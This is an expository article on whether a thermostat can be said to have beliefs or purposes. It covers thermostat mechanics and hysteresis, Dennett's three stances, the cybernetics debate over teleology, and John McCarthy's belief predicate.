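# Does a thermostat have beliefs? Mechanistic and mentalistic descriptions of simple machines

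## What does a thermostat do, and in what two ways can it be described?

A thermostat senses the temperature of a room, an oven or an engine and switches heating or cooling to keep that temperature near a chosen value. The Dutch inventor Cornelis Drebbel built one in England around 1620 for a chicken incubator, and in the 1830s the Scottish chemist Andrew Ure designed the bimetallic kind that many homes still have. People say that a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold or "wants" it warmer. Since the 1970s, philosophers and computer scientists have used the thermostat as an example in arguing about minds, and they disagree about whether such statements can be correct and what would make them correct.

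Suppose that on a winter morning the air in a hallway cools to just under 19 °C and the boiler starts. One can explain this mechanically. As the air cooled, a metal coil in the thermostat curled and pressed an electrical contact at its free end against a fixed one. Current then flowed to the boiler's gas valve, the valve opened and the burner lit. One can also say that the thermostat noticed that the hall was too cold, wanted it warmer, thought that starting the boiler would warm it, and so started the boiler.

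The story about the coil and the valve is a mechanistic description, which explains what a thing does in terms of its parts, their states and physical causes. The story about noticing and wanting is a mentalistic description, which explains what the thing does in terms of what it believes, wants, knows or intends. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, tells a similar story about a thermostat set to 65 °F, in which a perception is the input, an action is the output, and a belief and a desire connect them. Bennett doubts that anyone is entitled to talk this way about thermostats, but the story has the same form as an ordinary explanation of why a person got up and shut a window.

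### How the device works

The coil consists of two strips of different metals bonded together. One metal expands more than the other as it warms, so a change of temperature bends the pair. A person chooses the set point, the temperature that the thermostat is to keep, by moving a lever on the case. The lever turns the whole coil, which changes the temperature at which the contacts meet. A small magnet near the fixed contact pulls the contacts together when they are close and holds them, so the coil has to warm further before it can pull them apart.

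Take a thermostat with a set point of 20 °C. Writing T for the temperature at the coil, its behaviour comes to this:

- if T is below 19 °C, the heating goes on (or stays on);
- if T is above 21 °C, the heating goes off (or stays off);
- if T is anywhere from 19 to 21 °C, the heating stays as it was.

Engineers call the range from 19 to 21 the dead band, and they include it to prevent rapid switching. *Types of Feedback Control*, a University of Exeter physics teaching page, explains that with a single switching temperature, small random fluctuations near the set point would turn the heater rapidly on and off. The room's temperature swings somewhat more widely than the band because the heating element stays hot for a while after it loses power and keeps giving off heat.

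Because of the dead band, the heating may be on or off when the room is at 20 °C, the temperature set on the dial.

| Time | Hall | Heating | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:10 | 18.9 °C | on | the hall has just dropped below 19 |
| 06:40 | 20.0 °C | on | last outside the band on the cold side |
| 07:05 | 21.1 °C | off | the hall has just risen above 21 |
| 08:30 | 20.0 °C | off | last outside the band on the warm side |

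In IEEE Control Systems Magazine's *Ask the Experts* (2007), the engineer Dennis Bernstein explains the same effect, called hysteresis, using a furnace that comes on at 68 °F and goes off at 72. The name comes from a Greek word for lag, but Bernstein thinks it is a bad name because delay doesn't cause the effect. The gap between the two switching temperatures remains however slowly the house warms and cools. The gap exists because the system has more than one stable state at 70 °F, and its past determines which one it is in. Bernstein says the state depends on whether the temperature is rising or falling, which is right for a furnace cycling undisturbed. Strictly, it depends on whether the temperature was above or below the band between the switching temperatures when it was last outside it. If someone opens the front door while the heating is on and the hall cools from 20 to 19.5 °C, the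 temperature is falling but the heating stays on.

So the position of the switch depends partly on what happened earlier, and a mentalistic description has to account for this. At 20 °C, the natural belief to ascribe to the thermostat is that the hall is fine. But we would ascribe the same belief at 06:40 and at 08:30, even though the boiler is running at one time and idle at the other. Predicting whether the boiler is running requires another fact, about either the switch or the last hour.

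The thermostat, the boiler and the hall form a loop. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook, introduces the subject with a household furnace. A sensor measures the room's temperature, a controller subtracts the measurement from the set point, and the difference, which engineers call the error, determines what the furnace does. The furnace heats the house, the house loses heat to the cold air outside, and the sensor measures the result. If the set point is 20 °C and the hall is at 18 °C, the error is +2, so the boiler runs and the error shrinks. If the hall is at 22 °C, the error is −2, so the boiler stays off and the error shrinks as the walls lose heat. This is negative feedback, in which the gap between the actual state and a target state drives action that shrinks the gap. If an electrician wired the switch backwards,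 so that the boiler ran whenever the hall was too warm, the gap would grow. A timer that runs the boiler from six to eight every morning uses no feedback, because the hall's temperature doesn't affect it.

A calculation in the same chapter shows how much feedback can do. If a simple cruise control fixes the throttle in advance to hold a car at 65 miles per hour, a hill with a 1% slope slows the car by 5 miles per hour. If the controller also compares the speedometer with the target and corrects the throttle strongly enough, the hill slows the car by only about 0.05 miles per hour. The controller needs no separate information about the hill. A thermostat compensates for open doors and changes in the wind in the same way. Such devices look purposeful largely because they reach the same result in different circumstances by varying their output.

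Still, the thermostat responds only to the air touching its coil. Pearson gives the case of a thermostat in a living room with a roaring fire, while someone in the study is cold. One of the textbook's authors has the same problem when he uses the new ovens installed against the wall behind his thermostat. In the mechanistic description, the device is working normally, since the coil is warm and the contacts are therefore apart. In a mentalistic description, one might say that the thermostat is mistaken about the house, but one could equally say, with the coil and contacts in the same state, that it is right about the air beside the wall.

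### Belief, desire and intentionality

The word "belief" has a fairly settled meaning in philosophy. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines a belief as the attitude of regarding something as true. Having a belief typically disposes the believer to act as if it were true. For example, Sydney walks to the fridge because she thinks there is beer in it and would like one. Calling something a belief implies neither doubt nor deep conviction. Belief doesn't require reflection either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most of what a person believes is not on their mind at any given moment. The fact that a thermostat does not ponder anything therefore does little to settle whether it has beliefs.

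On the simplest theory of desire, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) records the objection that someone with a stutter is disposed to stutter but has no desire to. On the usual revision, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. If these definitions can apply to machines at all, a thermostat easily meets the first. It meets the second only if it has beliefs about what its switch does, so on that definition the case that it wants anything can be no stronger than the case that it believes anything. Other theories tie desire to pleasure in getting the thing desired, which implies that a device without feelings has no desires.

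Beliefs and desires both have intentionality, the property of being about something. A belief that the hall is cold is about the hall. Despite its name, intentionality has no special connection with doing things intentionally, and hopes, fears and memories have it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains that aboutness is puzzling because it does not behave like ordinary relations between things. Cleopatra cannot kiss Caesar unless he exists, but she can admire someone who never existed. Similarly, in the mentalistic description, the thermostat wants a hall at 20 °C, even though at six in the morning there is no such hall. The mechanistic description refers only to things that already exist, a lever in a certain position and a coil at a certain temperature.

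Franz Brentano brought the idea of intentionality into modern philosophy in the 1870s. He held that all mental states have it and that nothing else does. If he was right, and even one state of the coil is really about the hall, then the thermostat has a mental state. Those who find that absurd can deny that the coil's state is about anything or reject Brentano's thesis.

### Three ways to predict the boiler

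In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) distinguished three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting what a thing will do next. Each can be used to predict what the hallway thermostat will do.

From the physical stance, one predicts from the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics: *when the air falls just below 19 °C the coil will have curled far enough for the magnet to pull the contacts together, and current will open the gas valve.*

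From the design stance, one ignores the make-up and assumes that the thing works as it was designed to: *this is a thermostat set to 20 °C with a degree of slack either way, so the boiler will start when the hall drops below 19.*

From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, and expects it to act on them: *it wants the hall at about 20 °C and is about to find it too cold, so it will start the boiler.*

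The forecasts agree, but they rest on different assumptions. Someone who uses the design stance does not need to know whether the thermostat contains a coil or a silicon chip. John McCarthy (1990), in *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality*, recalls Dennett's example of a traveller who sets the alarm clock in a motel room without asking whether a balance wheel or a quartz crystal keeps its time. But a forecast made this way fails when the device is faulty. If the contacts have corroded, only someone who examines them can predict that the house will be cold in the morning. The intentional forecast is riskier still, because it assumes that the device is both working and well designed. Dennett saw no inconsistency in moving between the stances. His example was a chess computer, which its opponent, its redesigner and its repairman would each approach differently.

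The contrast between mechanistic and mentalistic description leaves out the design stance, which describes a machine by its purpose. "It is there to keep the hall at 20" states a purpose, which a physical description does not, but it ascribes no belief. Much casual talk about what thermostats want may mean no more than this. A defender of the mentalistic description must therefore show that it is handier than the physics of bimetal and also that it offers something the design description lacks, even though the design description of a thermostat is only one short sentence.

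The design stance may bring in beliefs, since designs usually have designers, but any such beliefs belong to the people who make and use the thermostat, not to the device. Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010), in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, find that Dennett's writings support two readings. Sometimes he treats the maker's intentions as irrelevant, since an old iron can be a doorstop and a mainframe computer can serve as an anchor. Elsewhere he describes reverse engineering as recovering the engineers' reasons. Vermaas and colleagues therefore propose two design stances, one that assumes only parts with functions and one that also assumes a designer with beliefs and goals. They also report Lynne Rudder Baker's argument that the idea of an artefact malfunctioning depends on what its designers or users intended. The argument has some merit, since a switch stuck shut at 30 °C still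 obeys the laws of physics and counts as broken only because somebody meant it to open.

### Why so simple a device makes a good test

Arguments about whether a dog, an infant or a stranger believes something are hard to settle because we don't know enough about what goes on inside them. Both sides of an argument about a dog can hope that brain research will one day prove them right. With a thermostat, everyone can already inspect the coil, the magnet and the wires, and everyone accepts the same rule for when the boiler runs. If two people still disagree about whether it believes that the hall is cold, they must disagree about what "belief" means, or about what a thing has to do or be to count as having one. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, chose the thermostat partly because he thought its simplicity makes it clearer what ascribing beliefs involves.

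Because the thermostat is so simple, conclusions about it may not apply to richer cases. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, calls it about as degenerate a case as could hold anyone's attention for more than a moment. Concluding that thermostats have no beliefs, for example, does not show whether chess programs or clams have any.

Much of the disagreement over the example comes from confusing separate questions, including whether the mentalistic description is true and whether it is useful. The answers to these two can differ. Dennett tells of an electrician who explained that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best paths. This was sound guidance for protecting a water pump, but hardly anyone would conclude from it that lightning has desires. Conversely, McCarthy held that it is legitimate to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat, but that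 nobody needs to do so to understand one.

Brentano's view of intentionality implies that anything with a belief must have a mind. McCarthy preferred to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, without combining them into a concept of mind, so a machine might have three beliefs, a goal and no other mental qualities. On McCarthy's view, one can say that the thermostat believes the hall is cold without saying that it understands what cold is or feels anything when the boiler starts.

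## Can a machine with feedback have a purpose?

Before philosophers argued about whether thermostats believe anything, they argued about whether a machine can have a purpose. "The boiler started in order to warm the hall" seems to explain the boiler's starting by a result that comes later, or never comes if the gas runs out. Explanation by purposes is called teleology, a word the philosopher Christian Wolff coined in 1728, as Ernst von Glasersfeld notes in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990). Many scientists came to distrust such explanations because they seemed to make a later event the cause of an earlier one.

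### Purpose defined by behaviour

The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow thought that science had discarded a useful concept, purpose. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), they defined it without mentioning minds or future causes. Their essay grew out of war work. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived.

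"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) sets aside whatever is inside an object. The object's input is any outside event that changes it, its output is any change it produces in its surroundings, and its behaviour is any change in it with respect to those surroundings. The paper then divides behaviour four times.

Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for what it does, and passive if the energy comes directly from the input or stays outside the object throughout. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, which steers using energy in the air. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation in time or space with another object or event.

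Purposeful behaviour involves feedback if signals from the goal change what the object does along the way. A snake striking at a frog gets no such signals, because the strike is over before its eyes and nerves can correct it. Feedback behaviour is predictive if the object acts on where its goal will be. A cat runs towards where the mouse will be, whereas an amoeba only follows the source it is reacting to.

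Rosenblueth and colleagues deny that all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to have no goal. A clock serves its owner's purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement is not directed towards any final condition. A gun can be fired at random. Their example of a machine with a purpose of its own is a target-seeking torpedo, and they reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback.

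The scheme led to a hypothesis about the brain. A light-seeking machine that corrects its course too strongly will overshoot, correct back, overshoot further and eventually miss. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull, do something very similar when they try to drink from a glass. The hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues conjectured from this likeness that the main function of the cerebellum is to control feedback in purposeful movement. This is some evidence that descriptions in terms of goals and errors are useful, but weaker evidence that the machine has a goal in the sense that the patient does.

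Their essay does not mention thermostats, but the divisions apply to one fairly easily.

| Division | An example on each side | Thermostat with its boiler |
|---|---|---|
| Active or passive | torpedo; soaring bird | active |
| Purposeful or not | torpedo; clock | purposeful |
| Feedback or not | amoeba following a source; snake striking | feedback |
| Predictive or not | cat chasing a mouse; amoeba | not predictive |

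The first row depends on what counts as the object. The thermostat on the wall, taken alone, is passive. Warm air supplies the energy that bends its coil, and the gas that heats the house never passes through it, so it resembles the soaring bird. The thermostat and boiler supply the energy of their own output only when taken together. Since the 1943 scheme subdivides only active behaviour, the heating system has a purpose under that scheme, but the thermostat alone does not. The last row holds for the simple hallway model, but a thermostat that works out how long the hall takes to warm, and starts the boiler early so that the hall is warm by seven, is predictive in the ordinary sense.

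The definition is weakest in the second row, which is the one that matters. Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that the words "may be interpreted" are vague, perhaps too vague for the distinction to be useful. They keep the distinction because of what people know about their own voluntary acts. Someone who decides to drink chooses to bring the glass to the mouth, but not which muscles to contract. They say this purpose is a physiological fact, not a matter of interpretation. That may be right about people, but it gives no reason to think that a torpedo's purpose is also a fact rather than an interpretation.

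Their narrower definition, in terms of feedback, requires somebody to decide what the goal is before there is an error to measure. They define the error as the difference between the object's present state and the final state *interpreted* as its purpose. The definition looks more exact because engineers can measure this difference once someone has chosen the goal.

### Which outcome is the goal?

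In 1948 Wiener published *Cybernetics*, a book on control in animals and machines that gave the new field its name, and scientists in many disciplines began to take up its ideas. This success led Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, to examine the earlier essay's definitions one at a time. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he found fault with nearly all of them.

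One complaint is that "behaviour" is defined too broadly. If it means any change in an object with respect to its surroundings, then a motionless object, such as a lamp post, is behaving whenever something moves past it. Counting only changes that take place in the object or that it brings about easily fixes this, and a lamp post would not pass the test for active behaviour anyway.

The word "correlation" causes more trouble. Taylor points out that Rosenblueth and colleagues use it once and never define it, and he takes them to mean only that two things are in some mutual relation. On that reading, almost anything that comes to a stop has reached a goal. For example, a battery-powered toy car that runs under a sofa and stalls has supplied its own energy and ended in a definite spatial relation to the sofa. The definition also fits the thermostat badly, because a hall being at 20 °C is not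 obviously a correlation in time or space with another object.

Taylor also objected to the claim that a system may reach a final condition. The thermostat illustrates the difficulty, since its hall warms through 20 °C, cools through it again an hour or so later, and never settles there. He objected as well to the way Rosenblueth and colleagues contrast vague terms, which have unclear borders, with general terms, which cover many things.

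More broadly, Taylor doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without implicitly relying on human purposes. The heating system in the hallway regularly keeps the hall near 20 °C, burns gas, wears down its contacts and raises the householder's bill. The obvious reason to call the temperature its goal and the gas bill a side effect is that we bought the system to keep warm, and that reason depends on our own purposes.

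Feedback supplies a better answer than Taylor allowed. If someone leaves a window open, the system burns more gas and the temperature stays about the same. It varies the rate of burning to keep the temperature steady, never the reverse. An observer who knew nothing about people or heating bills could discover this by opening and shutting windows. Gary Cziko makes the same point about cruise control in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter of his book *The Things We Do*. If the device is working, one can predict how long a journey will take but not how much fuel the car will use, because the device varies the fuel to hold the speed.

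However, the same test picks out an unexpected goal. As Cziko says, a control system controls what it senses. In the room with the roaring fire, the thermostat's coil stays warm, so the boiler stays off while the study goes cold. If the system's goal is whatever it keeps steady against disturbance, then its goal is a coil at about 20 °C. Saying that its goal is a warm *house*, and that the fire has fooled it, requires appealing to what the thermostat is for.

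Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, observing that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in their essay. They conceded that some purposeful behaviour is passive, such as the swing of a compass needle. This removes the odd result about the thermostat on the wall. But a needle that turns north has no sensor and corrects no error, so if its movement is purposeful, calling something purposeful tells us very little about it, and any informative distinction has to come from the definition by feedback.

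Rosenblueth and Wiener argue mainly from an example, which Cziko places at the head of another chapter, *The Engineering of Purpose*. A car follows a man along a road, plainly in order to run him down. They ask what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if the car had mechanical sense organs and controls instead of a human driver.

A man chased by a car should expect it to turn when he turns, whether a driver or a machine is steering. If "purposeful" describes behaviour that one can predict in this way, it applies to both cars. But the example describes only the chase. If the figure on the road turns out to be a scarecrow, a driver who wanted to kill a particular man will brake and look elsewhere, while a machine that steers towards upright shapes will drive on. Rosenblueth and Wiener could accept this, because it is another difference in behaviour and a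 better machine could remove it. They cannot accept that two cars might behave alike in every circumstance and yet only one of them have a purpose.

In answering them, Taylor argued that belief and desire were missing. People do not have to watch their own behaviour to find out what they are trying to do, so he thought a purpose must be more than a pattern that an observer sees. In his view, a thing acts purposefully when it desires something, believes that its behaviour will help to bring that about, and acts accordingly. He used "belief" broadly enough that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if he had never given the chair a thought. On this account, we must decide whether a thermostat has beliefs and desires before we can decide whether it has a purpose.

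### Serving a purpose and having one

The philosopher Hans Jonas, in *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953), accused the cyberneticists of confusing serving a purpose with having one. His examples of servo-mechanisms, machines that use their own errors to correct what they do, included the thermostat. A torpedo serves the purpose of the crew who fire it, and a thermostat that of the people who want a warm house, but in Jonas's view neither machine has a purpose of its own.

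The distinction between serving a purpose and having one is sound, and Rosenblueth and colleagues had relied on it when they said that a clock is made with a purpose but does not behave purposefully. They thought that feedback makes a machine's behavior purposeful, and Jonas denied it. The fact that a thermostat serves someone's purpose doesn't settle who is right, because a thing can serve one purpose and have another. A farm cat serves the farmer's purpose of keeping down mice, and it also wants the mouse. The fact that someone else supplied the goal doesn't settle the question either. A night watchman guards a warehouse because the owner pays him to, but once he has taken the job, keeping burglars out is his purpose too.

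Jonas argued that having a purpose requires need. A feedback machine connects a sensor directly to a motor. In an animal, something such as hunger or fear comes between sensing and moving, because the animal has to keep taking in food and air to exist. A machine exists whether or not it is running. A thermostat switched off in May will be unharmed in October, but a mouse that stopped taking in food and air for that long would be dead. The mouse therefore has a stake in what it does, while on Jonas's view nothing is at stake for the thermostat when the hall goes cold.

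This explains why it seems odd to feel sorry for a thermostat in a draughty house, but it works less well as a test for purpose. Many boilers have a frost thermostat, which fires the burner when the temperature nears freezing to keep the boiler's own pipes from bursting. The system's survival depends on this thermostat's success, yet it works exactly like the one in the hallway. Jonas could reply that the boiler would survive a mild winter without doing anything, whereas an animal renews its own body from minute to minute. But that reply makes being alive the test, and he would need to explain why only living things can have goals. People also pursue many goals unrelated to staying alive, and some that will kill them. Need may explain how purposes first arose, even if it is not part of every purpose.

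### What moves the boiler, and whose goal it is

The cyberneticists were right that goal-directed behaviour does not require the future to act on the past. When the boiler starts at ten past six, the cause is the position of the coil at that moment, which depends on the air in the hall and on where somebody left the lever. The warmth of the hall at seven plays no part. If the gas is off, the contacts close just the same, even though the hall will not get warm. In Cziko's account of the cybernetic view, present causes have present effects, but they run in a circle, since the boiler changes the air that controls it.

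That leaves room to doubt whether the boiler starts *because of* the goal in any sense. Ralph Barton Perry raised this doubt about the thermostat as early as 1917, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*. He agreed that a house with a thermostat tends to maintain its temperature, unlike a candle flame, which returns to its shape after a gust but does nothing to resist it. He even thought it would not be nonsense to call the set temperature good and an open window bad. But the thermostat responds to the stimulus according to a fixed rule, and the result merely follows. The response would occur because of the result only if it occurred when it led to that result and not otherwise.

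The hallway thermostat fails this test. Suppose an electrician mistakenly connects it to an air conditioner. When the hall drops below 19 °C, the contacts close, the hall gets colder, and the contacts stay closed all night. A dog whose basket got colder whenever it scratched at the blanket would eventually stop scratching. Perry therefore suggested reserving the language of purpose for adjustment that can itself change. The proposal is reasonable but strict, because Perry classed animal instinct as automatic too. By this standard, a bird that flies south by instinct has no more purpose than the thermostat has.

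The dispute did not settle whose goal the warm hall is. Cziko follows the control theorist William Powers in looking at where the target comes from. An operator can reset a thermostat or a cruise control, but no one can reset a taxi driver, who may ignore a request to slow down. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) complained that psychologists had dismissed control theory as a mere machine analogy and failed to describe control from the behaving system's point of view. In his theory, higher control systems inside an organism set the targets of lower ones.

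Some heating systems set a target from within. A controller with an outdoor sensor can raise the target temperature of the boiler's water when the weather turns cold. A person still chose the rule that the controller follows, but animals didn't choose to be hungry either. Evolution fixed that, and the hunger is still the animal's own. Perry thought it an accident that people had made the thermostat, since a mechanism like it might have arisen in nature and held its coil at 20 °C without serving anyone's purpose.

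## What did John McCarthy mean by saying that thermostats have beliefs?

According to Taylor, a thermostat has a purpose only if it has beliefs and desires. John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist who helped found the field of artificial intelligence, argued in the 1970s that a thermostat does have beliefs, though very few. He meant only that we can pair its states with sentences, such as "The room is too cold", in a way that meets the standards we use when we ascribe beliefs to people.

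McCarthy came to the subject from programming. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, he asks when it would be right to say that a reservation computer knows a customer wants a seat to Boston and could provide one, but won't. A program that plans trips would have to ascribe knowledge to travel agents and airline computers, so its programmer needs rules for ascribing it. McCarthy asked which mental qualities we should ascribe to a given physical system. Philosophers had often asked the converse, how to reduce mental qualities to physical ones.

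### Legitimate and useful ascriptions

McCarthy considers it *legitimate* to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He considers it *useful* when the ascription helps us understand the machine's structure, explain or predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it. He adds that ascribing beliefs is perhaps never logically required, even for people.

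Ascribing a belief to a machine can easily be legitimate without being very useful. McCarthy thinks beliefs are easiest to ascribe to machines whose structure we know, such as thermostats, but most useful to ascribe to things whose structure we hardly know. He admits that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to thermostats in order to study them. He defends doing so partly to provoke people who regard all such talk as intellectual sloppiness.

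The legitimacy test leaves open how much information has to carry over. If Anna thinks that the hall is too cold and wants it warmer, we can expect her to turn the heating on. The same sentence about the thermostat supports the same expectation, but about Anna it also supports many others, such as that she will probably say yes if asked whether she is cold and that she may fetch a jumper. McCarthy would not count this against the thermostat, because he ascribes mental qualities one at a time and refuses in advance to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X". In *What has AI in Common with Philosophy?*, McCarthy (1996) gave a looser test, under which a mental quality need only account for behaviour "to a sufficient degree".

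McCarthy does insist that ascribing a belief to a machine must be informative, which means it must distinguish the machine's present state from its other possible states, or this machine from others. "The thermostat believes the room is too cold" meets this requirement because the thermostat may believe something else an hour later.

### Why ascribe beliefs to a program we can read?

A critic might say that we ascribe beliefs only when we don't know how a thing works. McCarthy therefore considers a computer program whose complete listing we have, so that we could work out its behaviour without any concept of belief. He gives six reasons for ascribing beliefs to it anyway:

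1. We may know the program without being able to observe what state it is in, and beliefs and goals may be the easiest way to express what we can find out about that state.
2. A simulation may run a billion times too slowly, or require facts about the program's surroundings that we lack. A prediction from the program's beliefs may not need a computer at all.
3. We may be able to derive general statements about its behaviour that no finite number of simulations would give us.
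4. Its beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the details of the listing.
5. The designer probably had something like these beliefs and goals in mind. A repairer can often diagnose a fault as a false belief, and then read only enough of the listing to find out how the program stores that belief and what caused it.
6. The difference between two programs may be easiest to express as a difference in what they believe.

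McCarthy says that all these reasons come from limits on what we can find out and work out. They therefore give little support for ascribing beliefs to the hallway thermostat, whose whole "listing" is a three-line rule that anyone can apply in a moment.

McCarthy illustrates the problem of slow simulation with the Game of Life, the mathematician John Conway's grid of cells that turn on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Some patterns in Life work as computers that can copy themselves. McCarthy imagines such patterns as robots that compete and cooperate, and that know the rule of their world and its starting state. They still could not predict one another by simulation, because a simulation always runs more slowly than the world it copies. No shortcut could work for every pattern either, because a robot could use it to predict its own next move and then do something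 else. McCarthy concludes that a successful robot would have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to its rivals, though he admits he has no idea how to prove it. The example shows that someone can know a mechanism completely and still be unable to use that knowledge for prediction, but it gives no reason to ascribe beliefs to something as easy to simulate as a thermostat.

### The belief predicate

McCarthy's formal proposal begins with a belief predicate, B(s,p), a rule saying which sentences p a machine believes when it is in state s. For a simple thermostat he uses only three sentences. With the hallway thermostat's set point of 20 °C and its dead band from 19 to 21 °C, they are:

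| State of the coil | What the thermostat believes |
|---|---|
| below 19 °C | "The room is too cold" |
| from 19 to 21 °C | "The room is OK" |
| above 21 °C | "The room is too hot" |

McCarthy also gives the thermostat one goal, "The room should be OK". When it believes the room is too cold or too hot, it sends the furnace a message. He gives it no other beliefs, so it has no opinion about the weather or who won the battle of Waterloo, and it does not believe that it believes anything.

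The sentences that express the thermostat's beliefs come from whoever is describing the machine. McCarthy does not assume that the thermostat stores them or anything like them, and he notes that one could describe the machine in English and express its beliefs in French. He can therefore say that the thermostat believes the room is too cold without saying that it has a concept of cold.

The predicate assigns beliefs to inner states, not to behaviour. McCarthy distrusted purely behavioural definitions because one mental quality can stop another from showing. For example, a person may think someone is thick-headed but be too polite to say so. He also asks the reader to imagine a strict behaviourist trying to understand how a computer works. The behaviourist would make no progress by defining each of the computer's qualities by what it does. He could progress only by guessing at a whole inner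 structure of memory, arithmetic unit and control, and then testing the predictions.

### Judging a whole set of beliefs

One could define a belief predicate by which the thermostat believes that Napoleon won at Waterloo whenever its coil is below 19 °C. McCarthy needed a way to reject bad definitions like this, but he thought it was impossible to write one general formula that identifies the beliefs of every machine in every setting.

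He therefore turned to what he calls a second-order definition. A first-order predicate such as B applies to things like states and sentences, while a second-order predicate applies to other predicates. McCarthy's second-order predicate is β(W,M,B), which means that B is a good account of belief for machine M in world W. "Good" means that the beliefs B ascribes match our ideas of what the machine would believe, even if those beliefs are false.

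He gives seven criteria for a good B, all of them deliberately rather vague. The table applies each to the three-belief thermostat.

| Criterion | What McCarthy asks for | The hallway thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious consequences | the beliefs include sufficiently obvious consequences of one another | doubtful |
| Reasonable change | new beliefs come from observation, messages or inference, and beliefs don't change too fast | met while nobody moves the lever |
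| Consistency | the beliefs agree with one another as far as possible | met |
| Rational action | the machine does what it believes will achieve its goals | partly met |
| Communication | the machine believes what it asserts, unless it has a reason to lie | does not arise, as it only gives commands |
| Introspection | some machines have beliefs about their own beliefs | none needed |
| Economy | the beliefs are as few and as stable as the machine's behaviour and inner changes allow | mostly met |

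McCarthy briefly checks the beliefs he ascribes to the thermostat. He finds that they are consistent, come from observation and lead to action that fits the thermostat's goal, and that the thermostat does no reasoning. He calls the intellectual benefit of the exercise "modest".

McCarthy says that the thermostat's beliefs are consistent because they are independent of one another. But "The room is too cold" and "The room is too hot" contradict each other, so the thermostat is consistent only because it never holds both at once. The three-sentence predicate also leaves out an obvious consequence of "The room is too cold", that the room is not too hot. Adding it would make the predicate less simple.

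The criterion of rational action is harder to satisfy, because it requires the machine to do what it *believes* will achieve its goals. McCarthy's thermostat believes that the room is too cold, has the goal that the room be OK, and calls for heat, but it has no belief that heat from the furnace will warm the room. One could add a permanent belief that running the furnace warms the room. Since that belief never changes, it would give no information about the thermostat's present state, but it would distinguish this thermostat from one that controls an air conditioner. The added belief would also help if wanting something means being disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about, because a thermostat with only McCarthy's three beliefs wants nothing in that sense.

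### Stones, cars and the limits of economy

The economy criterion is meant to keep beliefs from spreading to everything. McCarthy states part of it exactly. Suppose that whenever B₁ ascribes a belief, B₂ ascribes it too, but B₂ also ascribes some that B₁ does not:

∀s,p (B₁(s,p) → B₂(s,p)), but not the other way round.

If two belief predicates account for the same outputs and changes of state, we should prefer the one that ascribes fewer beliefs. Suppose one predicate says that a stone always believes it is comfortable where it is, and another ascribes no beliefs to the stone. The stone never changes or does anything, so there is nothing to account for, and we should conclude that it has no beliefs. The thermostat does have beliefs by this rule, because a predicate that ascribed none would not account for its calls for heat.

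This works for the stone McCarthy describes, but real stones sometimes roll downhill. One could propose that a rolling stone wants to be lower and believes that the way down is to its left. This accounts for the stone's path, which a predicate that ascribes no beliefs does not. Gravity explains the path much better, but that doesn't distinguish the stone from the thermostat, because the bending of the coil explains the boiler's starting at least as well as the thermostat's beliefs do. McCarthy uses his criteria to rank belief predicates only against one another, never against a mechanistic description. He treats that comparison as a question of usefulness, and he admits that ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is not very useful.

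In a note in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy concedes that it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to cars, although they are more complex than thermostats, and that the same may be true of a computer's hardware without its program. He concludes that having beliefs does not depend mainly on complexity. This seems right, but he does not explain why cars are a hard case. His criteria don't obviously rule out saying that a car believes its driver wants to go faster and wants to comply. The computer scientist Yoav Shoham later tried a similar description on a light switch.

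### What the beliefs leave out

McCarthy says that his thermostat has no opinion about whether the heat is on. So when the hall is at 20 °C, its belief is "The room is OK" whether the boiler is running, as at 06:40, or idle, as at 08:30.

Whether this counts against the predicate depends on which part of the heating system stores the last command. McCarthy describes a thermostat that sends messages. If the furnace stays on or off until it gets a new message, the three beliefs account for everything the thermostat does. It sends "on" when it believes the room is too cold, "off" when it believes the room is too hot, and nothing in between. The hallway thermostat, however, stores the command in its own contacts, which stay open or closed. The predicate therefore leaves out an inner state that controls the boiler, although McCarthy wanted a good predicate to account for inner changes as far as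 is reasonable.

One remedy is to base the thermostat's beliefs on its contacts instead of its coil. When the contacts are closed, the thermostat believes that the room needs heat, and when they are open, it believes that the room doesn't. These beliefs always match whether the boiler is on, and there are two of them instead of three. McCarthy (2006), in *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy*, also gives the thermostat only two beliefs, that the room is too hot and that it is too cold, but he does not say which states they correspond to. The drawback of using the contacts is that the thermostat believes at 06:40 that a hall at exactly 20 °C needs heat, and at 08:30 that a hall at the same temperature doesn't.

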